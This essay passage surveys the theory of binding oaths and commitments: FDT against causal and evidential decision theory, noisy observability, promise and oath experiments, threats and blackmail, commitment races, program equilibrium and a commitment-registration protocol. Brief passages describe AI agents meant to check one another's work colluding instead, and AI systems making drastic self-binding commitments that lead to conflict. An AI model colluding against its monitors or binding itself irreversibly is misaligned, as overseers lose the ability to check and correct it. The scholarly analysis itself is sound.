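In the two famous puzzles, the forecaster only has to be slightly better than a coin toss, because the million is worth so much more than the thousand. In the small games, compared with being distrusted, the swearer gains 1 if it is trusted and keeps its oath, and 2 if it is trusted and breaks it. Keeping the oath is therefore the better policy only if the rival is right more than twice as often as he is wrong. An argument that works for Newcomb's predictor may fail when the rival is only a moderately good judge of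 character.

Decision theorists disagree about whether these averages give the agent a reason to act. A causal theorist accepts them as a reason to bind herself before the forecast, if binding will affect it, but not as a reason to keep a commitment afterwards. An evidential theorist accepts the calculation in Newcomb's problem but not in the other three cases, where, as with transparent boxes, she already knows what the other party did. Gauthier's test supports keeping the commitment in the hitchhiker's case and the promise game, but not in the threat game. A proponent of FDT accepts the calculation in all four cases.

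FDT requires the forecast to depend on how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist gives up smoking because smokers are likelier to have the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision. Similarly, a rival might trust everyone from a certain town because people there usually keep their word. He may be right 80 per cent of the time, but he would trust an FDT agent from that town however it decided, so his record gives the agent no reason to honour his trust.

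### When the rival sees the oath imperfectly

Schelling required that the rival see the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the rival sees eliminates the advantage of committing first. His leader-follower example, which Turocy (2016) sets out in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, has the same incentives as the promise game, because subtracting 2 from each of the leader's payoffs gives the swearer's, and in both games the second player gains 1 by responding correctly to what the first has done.

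Suppose the swearer can either bind itself to honour or secretly remain free to exploit. The rival then gets a report of which it chose, and such reports are right 99 times in 100. If he is certain that the swearer binds itself, he will treat any report to the contrary as an error and trust the swearer anyway. But then the swearer would do better to remain free, getting 4 instead of 3. So he cannot reasonably be certain that it binds itself.

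If the rival is certain that the swearer remains free, he ignores any report that it has bound itself, and distrusts it. Binding would then bring the swearer 1 instead of 2, so it remains free, as he believed. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and a pure strategy is one that involves no randomising. Both players get 2, the same as they would without oaths.

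Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. With the same 99 per cent accurate report, the promise game has another equilibrium in which the swearer binds itself 99 per cent of the time. The rival always trusts after a favourable report and trusts about 49 per cent of the time after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report is then equally likely to describe a bound swearer wrongly or a free swearer correctly. The rival therefore puts the chance that the swearer is bound at exactly 1/2, which leaves him indifferent between trusting and not trusting. The swearer's average payoff is about 2.99, almost as much as if the rival could see its oath perfectly. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is at least 75 per cent accurate.

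There is also a third equilibrium, in which the swearer binds itself only 1 per cent of the time and averages about 2.01. Van Damme and Hurkens show that a theory for choosing among equilibria, based on work by Harsanyi and Selten, selects the one where the swearer nearly always binds itself. The theory describes players who reason their way to an equilibrium, but players who learn by trial and error may reach a different one. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, applied a wide range of evolutionary and learning processes to Bagwell's game and found that almost all of them can lead to the equilibrium where committing first brings no advantage.

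A similar problem arises if the rival can see the oath perfectly but must pay a small fee to look. If he is sure what he will find, he won't pay, and the swearer then does not need to bind itself. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small fee gives the players the same payoffs they would get if the commitment were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also keep its value among rational players when the second player chooses how much precision to pay for.

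Threats are vulnerable for a slightly different reason. If the rival leaves the treasure alone whatever he hears, the swearer gets 10 whether or not it has really bound itself, so it gains nothing by faking the oath. But if the binding device costs anything, the swearer saves that cost by only pretending to have one, and the rival again has reason to doubt the oath.

Bagwell's argument also assumes that the swearer reasons causally, treating the rival's certainty as fixed when it considers secretly remaining free. An FDT agent might not treat that certainty as fixed if it thought the rival had become certain by working out the agent's decision. It would then expect that if it chose to remain free, the rival would have foreseen this and would distrust it.

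### An experiment with noisy commitments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. In each of three conditions, 20 first movers and 20 second movers played five rounds for small sums of money, never meeting the same opponent twice. First movers could either commit to the move that would pay them best if the second mover responded to it, or choose the move that Bagwell's argument predicts.

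In the noisy conditions, each first mover put a written choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite one on the outside. Second movers had to respond before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with the higher level of noise.

| Chance of a false report | Committed in the first round | Committed in the last round |
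|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction fits the first round at the higher noise level fairly well, but experienced players moved steadily away from it. The reason is that second movers mostly believed what was on the envelope. After a report that the first mover had committed, they acted as though it were false in only 16 of 212 cases. First movers learned this and committed more often. (Huck and Müller suspect that the players without noise grew bored, which would explain why fewer of them committed than in the 1 per cent condition.)

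The results agree better with van Damme and Hurkens, though they don't show that the players were randomising as the theory requires. Second movers rarely received an unfavourable report in the later rounds, so there is little evidence of how they would have responded to one. A simpler explanation is that people believe a fairly reliable report. If so, an oath can work when the rival doesn't reason as far as Bagwell's players do.

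### Dispositions that others can partly read

If the swearer keeps its word because of its character, the rival has no device to inspect and must judge the swearer itself. Gauthier's case for constrained maximisation relies on people's ability to do this. He calls people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but without certainty. The economist Robert Frank suggests how in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argues that emotions such as guilt and anger make people keep promises and carry out threats against their own interest, and that these emotions show in faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake. In an experiment he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would cheat in a single prisoner's dilemma.

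Judging character better than chance may not be enough. In the promise game, being honourable benefits a swearer only if the rival judges the swearer's character correctly more than two thirds of the time and acts on that judgement. Whether he acts on it depends on how common honourable swearers are. Suppose his judgements are 70 per cent accurate and he trusts anyone he thinks is more than 1/3 likely to honour the promise.

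- If fewer than about 18 per cent of swearers are honourable, he distrusts even those who look honest, because most of them are exploiters he has misread.
- If more than about 54 per cent are honourable, he trusts even those who look dishonest, so exploiters get 4 every time.

Between these limits he follows his reading, and honourable swearers average 2.7 while exploiters average 2.6. If more profitable dispositions spread, honourable swearers will increase to about 54 per cent of the population, at which point exploiting becomes profitable again. Frank also expects honest people and cheats to coexist. If readings are 99 per cent accurate, the upper limit rises to about 98 per cent. Bagwell's problem recurs here, with a population in place of a single swearer, because when almost everyone is honest, nobody has much reason to act on signs of dishonesty.

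An FDT agent needs neither a binding device nor a disposition acquired beforehand, since it acts as it would have bound itself to act. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has followers of FDT, CDT and EDT compete directly, and argues that FDT also performs well in more classical games. He points out that followers of all three theories seek the highest expected utility but differ in how they imagine the alternatives to what they actually do. He would therefore choose among the theories by how well their followers achieve that aim, without first settling which way of imagining alternatives makes the most metaphysical sense.

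An evolutionary contest can show which agents prosper in a given environment, but Parfit could accept the result and still say that the winners sometimes act irrationally. The result also depends on how well the competitors can predict one another. An FDT agent facing a rival whose predictions are only 60 per cent accurate would average 2.6 by honouring trust and 2.8 by exploiting it, so FDT recommends exploiting it. To know whether to trust a swearer who follows FDT, a rival therefore also needs to know how accurate the swearer thinks the rival's predictions are.

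### Whether people keep promises that nobody enforces

Rivals in ordinary life have some experience of how people behave after giving their word. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this behavior in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), using a game much like the promise game. The first player can take $5 for each of them or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or cooperate, which gives the second player $10 and the first player $10 on average. Chance sometimes leaves the first player with nothing even when the second cooperates, so a first player who gets nothing can't be sure he was cheated. On average, he does better by trusting if the chance of cooperation is above 1/2.

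The share of second players who cooperated rose from 44 per cent when they could not communicate to 67 per cent when they could first send a message, which was often a promise. The share of first players who trusted them rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Each condition had just over 40 pairs. Although nothing enforced these messages, they raised the chance of cooperation from below the rival's threshold to above it. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to.

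In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg separated that guilt from attachment to one's own word. After the players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them new partners. Of the players who had made a promise, about three quarters cooperated if they kept their partner, but just over half did if their new partner had received a promise from someone else, even though that partner expected just as much. A rival should therefore be careful about relying on a promise that someone other than its maker will have to carry out.

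Most experiments with formal oaths concern telling the truth. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, asked players to sign a voluntary truth-telling oath before they exchanged messages and played a coordination game, in which both players gain if their choices match. Coordination rose by nearly 50 per cent. Senders were more truthful and receivers trusted their messages more, so the oath affected the rival as well as the swearer.

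In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) gave people chances to lie for money under four sets of payoffs. The oath halved the number of lies when the experimenters reminded people that "a lie is a lie", but had a weaker effect when they used neutral language. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a similar oath reduced dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent. That difference could fairly easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.070 on a one-sided test), though the oath cut selfish lies by more than half. Selfish lies harm the receiver, so they are closer to exploiting a rival than lies that benefit both sides are.

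Larger studies have found smaller effects. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, reported their earnings, and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequence, according to *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* in Scientific American. The table gives four of the 22 conditions, each with about 950 to 1,000 people.

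| Oath | Average share of earnings reported | People who reported dishonestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn upon one's honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| To report one's final income from the task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference. Overall, the oaths raised honesty by 0.09 standard deviations, a very small effect. The most effective oath raised it by about 0.17 after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for luck, which usually inflates the top result in a large comparison. An earlier review of 124 effects found an average of 0.27, but correcting for unpublished failures could reduce that to 0.14.

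The most effective oath named the exact act it covered, which fits Schelling's advice to tie commitments to acts that leave little room for argument. Swearing on one's honour added nothing to the plain declaration. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* reports another experiment, in which an oath made online workers less likely to tell the biggest possible lie but had a negligible effect on whether they shirked the task.

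Even the best of these oaths might make no difference to a rational rival. Almost 69 per cent of people in the tax game reported honestly without swearing anything. If the same proportion would honour a rival's trust without an oath, he should trust them whether or not they swear. He would also struggle to tell which oaths to take seriously, since neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best.

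Participants who kept the oath gave up only small sums. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers on the tax study, warns in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that it is difficult to generalise from the results even to real tax evasion. A rival therefore can't use them to predict how people would behave if keeping their word meant losing their savings or risking their lives.

These experiments are an even poorer guide to threats, because none of the oaths or promises committed anyone to harm another person. Kindness, guilt and habit usually also push participants to keep a promise or tell the truth. In the threat game, the swearer has to ruin both itself and the thief after a theft, and only anger is likely to help it do so. In the noise-free condition of Huck and Müller's experiment, two of the 20 second movers gave up money in the second round to punish first movers who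 had committed themselves, and one of them did so in every later round. Neither had threatened anyone beforehand. Some people will evidently retaliate without an oath when they lose little by it, but that is weak evidence that an oath would make them retaliate when doing so would ruin them.

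## When the rival can commit too

An agent that swears a binding oath counts on its rival to do whatever is then best for himself. But the rival may also have bound himself, perhaps to ignore threats or to carry out his own.

### Blackmail by a predictor

The blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that publishing it would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each, and that once she starts the program that publishes it, only his payment can stop it. She therefore starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay.

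The table shows what the victim loses to a blackmailer whose forecasts are perfect, and what he would lose to one who had bound herself to threaten everybody.

| | She threatens only those who will pay | She threatens everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Victim who would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Victim who would refuse | nothing | $1,000,000 |

Causal and evidential theorists pay once they have the letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The first blackmailer therefore targets them and leaves alone FDT agents, who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even after receiving the letter, an FDT agent would not want to follow causal decision theory just this once. If it were an agent that would switch, the blackmailer would have foreseen that it would pay.

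A predictor can also extract money without threatening anything. One example is XOR blackmail, named after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to tell her that exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential theorist pays, because paying would be good news about the house. But the payment has no effect on the termites. If they infest one such house in a hundred, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Causal theorists and FDT agents both refuse.

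Refusing to pay the original blackmailer works only because she predicts whether the victim will pay before she threatens him. If she has bound herself to threaten everybody, refusing costs him $1,000,000 and saves him $1,000. An FDT agent who can't tell which kind of blackmailer he is facing would do better to pay if more than one in a thousand threatens people regardless.

But if victims pay blackmailers who have bound themselves, every blackmailer has a reason to bind herself. A victim who refuses to pay even these blackmailers removes that reason, but he loses $1,000,000 whenever he meets one who bound herself without considering how he would respond. So the right policy depends on why blackmailers commit, which a victim may be unable to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. They say the difference seems to matter only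 in dilemmas with several agents, and they set it aside.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit had already considered both kinds of commitment in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines people who are transparent, meaning that others can see their dispositions, and who never do what they believe will be worse for them. If one of them becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, the others will believe him and give in. He might use this power only to defend himself. But he could also refuse to cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the proceeds, or threaten to destroy everyone, himself included, unless the others become his slaves.

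The answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who disregards threats even when this will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller who can see her disposition has no reason to threaten her, since she would ignore the threat and he would then have to make himself worse off by carrying it out. Parfit concludes that transparent people would probably do best to keep their promises and ignore threats.

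In the threat game, the rival could become a threat-ignorer who takes the treasure whatever the swearer has vowed. The result depends on which player learns of the other's commitment in time.

| | Rival | Swearer |
|---|---|---|
| The rival learns of the vow to pursue before he has bound himself | 0 | 10 |
| The swearer learns that the rival ignores threats before it has vowed | 5 | 4 |
| Each binds itself before learning what the other has done | −10 | −6 |

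The rival gains nothing by secretly committing to ignore threats. If the swearer hasn't vowed to pursue him, it will yield anyway, and if it has, he will be ruined. The promise game has no such conflict, because the rival wants the swearer to keep its oath.

Parfit illustrates his argument with two people on a desert island. One has become a threat-fulfiller, and he makes the other his slave by regularly threatening to blow up the island. The slave can free herself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Parfit says this works only because the bomber foolishly did not threaten to disregard such a change. A more careful bomber would have made that threat at the start, so the slave would have needed to change before he did.

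She does become a threat-ignorer, and this works well until the bomber briefly forgets her disposition and threatens to blow them both up unless she hands over a coconut. She refuses, and they die. Parfit says of her, as he does of the man who drank the drug, that acquiring the disposition was rational but acting on it was not. An FDT agent that thought such lapses were rare enough would also refuse, just as it takes the left-hand box in Bomb.

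Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, uses the island story to argue against Gauthier, whose test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. In the original story, under this test, the slave may hand over the coconut, because becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out badly for her. Parfit then supposes that her disposition had saved her life earlier. She is now better off for having acquired it, even if it is about to kill her, so by Gauthier's test she should refuse and die. In a further version, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut.

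Gauthier could reply that an agent should act on a disposition only while having it still benefits the agent. This rule would save the slave, but it would also let the swearer in the promise game exploit his rival once the rival has trusted him, because being trustworthy benefits the swearer only until then. Parfit grants that the original rule has some appeal for promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to stay trustworthy when it becomes a burden. He sees no such appeal in dying for a disposition that used to be useful. His objection seems strong against Gauthier, who wanted a single rule to cover both cases.

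### Two drivers who can both swear

Chicken is the standard game for studying what happens when both sides want to make the same commitment. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair gives the rival's first and the swearer's second.

| | Rival swerves | Rival drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swearer swerves | 3, 3 | 4, 1 |
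| Swearer drives straight | 1, 4 | −10, −10 |

Each driver prefers to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. Suppose that by custom both drivers swerve if neither has sworn an oath, and that each sees any oath the other has sworn before they meet. If only one driver can swear an oath, that driver swears to go straight. The rival then has to swerve, so the driver who swore gets 4 instead of 3, and the rival gets 1.

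Now suppose both drivers can swear and must decide simultaneously whether to do it. If the rival swears with probability *s*, a driver expects 4(1 − *s*) − 10*s* from swearing and 3(1 − *s*) + *s* from not swearing. These are equal when *s* is 1/12. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swears and the other doesn't, but the drivers have no way of knowing which of them should swear. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each swears with probability 1/12. They crash once in 144 plays on average, and each expects about 2.83.

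Both would be better off if neither could swear, since each would then get 3. But neither would want to give up the ability alone, because its rival would then swear every time and leave it with 1.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes a more general form of this problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, even ones made to exploit them. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

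In Chicken, this can make it seem better to know less. Suppose the swearer waits to see whether the rival has sworn before deciding whether to swear. If the rival has sworn, the swearer can only swerve and get 1. If not, the swearer can swear and get 4. A rival who knows that the swearer will wait therefore swears, and the swearer gets 1 instead of the 2.83 it would have averaged by deciding without looking. Looking hurts the swearer only when the rival expects it to look and give way. If the rival swore with probability 1/12, unaware that the swearer was going to look, the swearer would average 3.75.

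Kokotajlo stresses that one side can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. An agent that works out its rival's commitment by reasoning is in the same position as one that has seen it. If the rival can foresee that the agent will work this out and give way, he has a reason to commit. The agent may then be tempted to stop thinking about the rival and make its own commitment.

He also compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. The agent in effect settles how to respond to every threat and offer it might receive. If it does this early, a rival can no longer control it just by committing before they meet. But its policy then depends on what it believed at the time, including any mistakes about game theory or other agents. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so each has to decide how long to think before it commits.

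The greatest danger is that two agents make incompatible commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other applies the same test with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

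These two standards of fairness can conflict. In a hypothetical example, two agents can share $12 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. The second agent has no use for more than $6.

| Standard | What it requires | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | $6 | $6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each gets the same fraction of the most it could have got | $8 | $4 |

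If the first agent has bound itself to reject anything below $8 and the second to reject anything below $6, their demands total $14, which is more than there is to divide, so both get nothing. Each considers its own demand fair and the other's extortion. If they had met before committing, either would have preferred the smaller share to nothing.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming in time to choose better commitments. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. He is not certain that the problem is big, and he admits that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks AI systems might be more prone to them, partly because they could make drastic commitments by altering their own code. He resolved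 to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

Kokotajlo has since become fairly optimistic, though he still treats the problem as a priority. He points out that bullying is worthwhile only if most of the agents a bully meets will give in. If many of them have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, the bully will mostly get into fights. He also suggests that an agent could put off thinking about what particular rivals might do until it has a better theory of bargaining. It could then keep learning about other things without giving those rivals an advantage.

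### Whether updateless agents have to race

Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents need to avoid information. On his account, an updateless agent learns by responding to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It can therefore learn a fact and still ignore it, if that is what its earlier self would have wanted. The only exception would be when a rival punishes the agent merely for having learned something, even though doing so leaves the rival worse off.

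An updateless driver in Chicken can therefore look at the rival's oath without having to give way. Suppose that whenever the rival has sworn to drive straight, the driver goes straight one time in ten and otherwise swerves. A rival who swears then averages 2.6, which is less than the 3 he gets by not swearing. If he knows the policy, he won't swear, and both drivers will get 3. Any probability of going straight above 1/14 would deter him.

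When a rival swears anyway, a driver that goes straight one time in ten averages −0.1, whereas always swerving would give it 1. But a driver known to always swerve gets only 1, since every rival will swear against it. Going straight one time in ten does better than that unless more than about 65 per cent of rivals swear regardless. If the driver always went straight against a rival who had sworn, that threshold would be about 15 per cent.

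The researcher Martín Soto accepts that updateless agents can learn, but denies that this solves the problem. An agent still has to decide in advance which information its actions should depend on. If it adapts to what it learns about a rival, it can avoid a crash, but the rival may exploit this. Soto argues that no rule can settle this trade-off without relying on the agent's prior, or initial beliefs. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash.

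Two updateless drivers could both go wrong in this way while applying their theory correctly. Suppose each is initially 95 per cent sure that the other will not swear. Each then expects 3.3 from swearing and 2.9 from not swearing, so both swear and crash. A driver could add an exception to its oath, allowing it to swerve if the other has sworn too. But that driver will then give way to anyone whose oath has no exception, and a driver who is 95 per cent sure of not needing the exception may prefer to leave it out.

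Others have suggested a compromise in which an agent stays updateless about what it observes but always acts on what it works out by thinking. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replies that this would be safe if everyone did it, but that some agents might still expect to gain by committing before thinking things through.

Soto and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether greater intelligence would help. Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to find ways to reach agreements that leave neither side needlessly worse off. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which gets no easier as one improves. More intelligent agents could find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to secure a larger share. Soto's argument shows that updatelessness alone does not guarantee cooperation, but not that clashes are likely. Their likelihood depends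 on the priors agents actually have, and Soto allows that practical measures might make the problem very small.

### Programs that read each other

If each driver's commitment could depend on the other's, they might avoid both the crash and the race. But "I will cooperate if you will" seems circular when both sides say it, because neither has committed to anything until the other has. Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this problem in 2004 by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

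*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models as players of such games. It uses the standard name "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium in which the strategies are programs.

In this example of a prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 4 and the other gets 1. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and betrays otherwise. The table shows what the second player can get in response.

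| Second player's program | What the first program does | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the first | cooperates | 3 |
| Always betray | betrays | 2 |
| Always cooperate | betrays | 1 |
| Anything else | betrays | at most 2 |

The second player's best reply is to submit a copy of the first player's program, and vice versa. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although betrayal is always better in the ordinary game. The programs avoid circularity because they compare texts instead of trying to predict each other's moves.

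Comparing texts is also the method's main weakness, since two programs with the same purpose will defect against each other if their texts differ by a single character. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's proof seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect neither to find a proof.

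Two FairBots cooperate with each other, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. FairBot's formal system can prove this conditional from the program's code alone. The logician Martin Löb proved that any such system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

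A real program cannot search forever, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks only at proofs up to a fixed length. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Nobody can exploit such a program as long as its formal system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will too.

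These programs are riskier in Chicken. Suppose each driver submits a program that swerves if the other's text is identical and drives straight otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, and a driver who submits anything else gets at most 1, so this is also a program equilibrium. But if the drivers write their programs independently and the texts differ slightly, they crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same mismatch would lower each player's payoff by only 1.

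Using proofs solves the problem of different wording, but the same approach can fail in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when FairBot meets a program that always betrays, betraying it in return is FairBot's best move anyway. A similar program in Chicken would swerve only if it could prove that the other driver will swerve. When it meets a program that always drives straight, it crashes and gets −10, when swerving would have brought 1. Like Parfit's threat-ignorer, it deters rivals who read it before committing themselves but suffers badly against any who commit without reading it.

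### The commitment folk theorem

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet consider two players who can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, or decline to commit. They prove that the players can reach, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that they could achieve by coordinating their moves, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for a similar result about repeated games.

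In Chicken, each driver can guarantee itself 1 by swerving. The table lists some of the outcomes that suitable commitments can therefore support.

| Outcome | Rival | Swearer |
|---|---|---|
| Both always swerve | 3 | 3 |
| The swearer always drives straight and the rival swerves | 1 | 4 |
| The rival always drives straight and the swearer swerves | 4 | 1 |
| They crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve | 1.7 | 1.7 |

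The last outcome is absurd, since both drivers would be better off if they always swerved. It can still be an equilibrium, because if either driver changes its commitment, the other responds by driving straight, which leaves the first with a payoff of at most 1.

The theorem therefore shows which outcomes conditional commitments can support, but not which one the players will reach. This gap is serious when they have to choose their commitments separately. If each driver submits a program designed to secure 4 for itself, they crash, even though each program belongs to some equilibrium. They could avoid this if they both found the same outcome obvious, such as an equal split, but the two agents sharing $12 disagreed about what an equal split was. Each player also still has a reason to reveal its program first, so that the other has to adapt to it.

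Recent experiments give some reason to expect cooperation when both players prefer it. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about each other, as when an AI system knows which company built its opponent but can't inspect it. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving programs more information increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which more successful programs become more common. The replicator result matters for equilibrium selection because mutual betrayal remains an equilibrium even when the programs can read each other completely.

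It is less informative about Chicken, where the drivers disagree about which equilibrium is best. Duclaux and colleagues use it to model harmful cooperation, in which AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work collude instead. They suggest that designers may want to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

Writing programs that can reliably analyse each other's code has also proved difficult. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the most successful entries in a 2013 tournament for the prisoner's dilemma ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was too unreliable. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. The paper proposes that players publish their strategies and let a language model judge how they apply. This could make small differences in wording matter less, but the players would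 have to trust the judge.

### Oaths with a trial period

Another proposal, the Boomerang protocol, came out of an AI safety research programme and is meant to prevent crashes by giving agents time to withdraw their commitments. It requires a shared system for registering commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment begins with a trial period of fixed length, during which it isn't binding. Before the period ends, the agent must submit a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, scrambled so that nobody else can read it and the agent can't change it later. The agent reveals the decision once the period is over.

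The agent that registered its commitment later has the additional right to make its final decision depend on what the earlier agent decides. Suppose the swearer in Chicken registers an oath to drive straight, and the rival registers the same oath a second later, before he has seen the swearer's. Under ordinary rules, they would crash. Under the protocol, the rival can decide to withdraw his oath if the swearer keeps its own. The swearer keeps its oath, the rival swerves, and they get 4 and 1 instead of −10 each.

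An agent might try to start a new race by announcing its final decision early. To discourage this, the protocol lets anyone who learns the decision before the trial period ends cancel the commitment. For example, a rival who hears the swearer announce that it will certainly drive straight can cancel the swearer's oath.

The protocol also allows the agents to improve on the first result. If the drivers can transfer payoffs like money, the rival could offer the swearer 1.5 to withdraw its oath. Both would then swerve, leaving the swearer with 4.5 and the rival with 1.5, a gain of 0.5 each. The swearer needs a guarantee that the rival will make the transfer, so an additional rule lets the swearer's decision depend on the rival's later decision.

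These rules make an accidental crash less likely, but they don't remove the advantage of being first. The swearer gets 3 more than the rival because it registered a second earlier. The proposal allows a race at the start to prevent later ones, which seems reasonable when a crash is so bad. The rules also don't force the later driver to withdraw his oath. He might keep it hoping the swearer will lose its nerve, or to build a reputation for ruthlessness that helps him in other games.

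Agents could also evade the secrecy rule by paying a trusted intermediary to submit a decision for them and never reveal the scrambled details. The intermediary's reputation would make the decision credible before the trial period ended. According to the proposal, the most serious difficulty is persuading agents to use the system at all. Anyone who can make a binding commitment elsewhere can avoid the trial period, so the system must be cheaper or more credible than the alternatives, or other participants must penalise those who go outside it.

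A trial period also helps only agents that are willing to reconsider. The two agents sharing $12 could register their demands, discover that they conflict, and still get nothing, because neither would withdraw its demand if each had already made itself unable to accept a share it considers unfair.

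## Oaths that meet circumstances the swearer did not foresee

If a swearer in the threat game expects one rival in ten to defy it, it will sooner or later have to pursue a thief and end up with −6. It included that loss when it calculated that the threat would bring 8.4 on average, against 4 without one, so meeting a defiant rival gives it no new reason to think the oath was a mistake. The chooser in Bomb is in the same position, because she knew from the start that the predictor could err.

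Suppose the swearer has vowed to pursue anyone who takes the treasure, and a neighbour carries it out of the house because the house is on fire. The swearer had never thought about fires, so the 8.4 doesn't account for them, even as an unlikely event. Taken literally, the oath requires the swearer to ruin itself and a neighbour who was trying to help. Gauthier and the defenders of FDT disagree about what to do with the tenth rival, but the calculations they argue over don't include the neighbour.

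### Vows with no excuses

Liberman, in *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, asks how anyone could rationally make a commitment that allows for no exceptions, given how unpredictable life is. She compares vows with weaker commitments. Someone who intends to go to a concert tonight may change her mind because she is tired. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month should refuse a friend's excellent wine, but may accept champagne from a host who would be deeply offended by a refusal. Someone who has vowed not to drink should refuse the champagne too. Liberman therefore defines a vow as a resolution without excusing conditions. She allows only for accidents, such as eating a sauce that turns out to contain alcohol, and for vows that become impossible to keep. She doesn't count a vow as a promise to oneself, because of Hobbes's point that anyone who can bind himself can also release himself.

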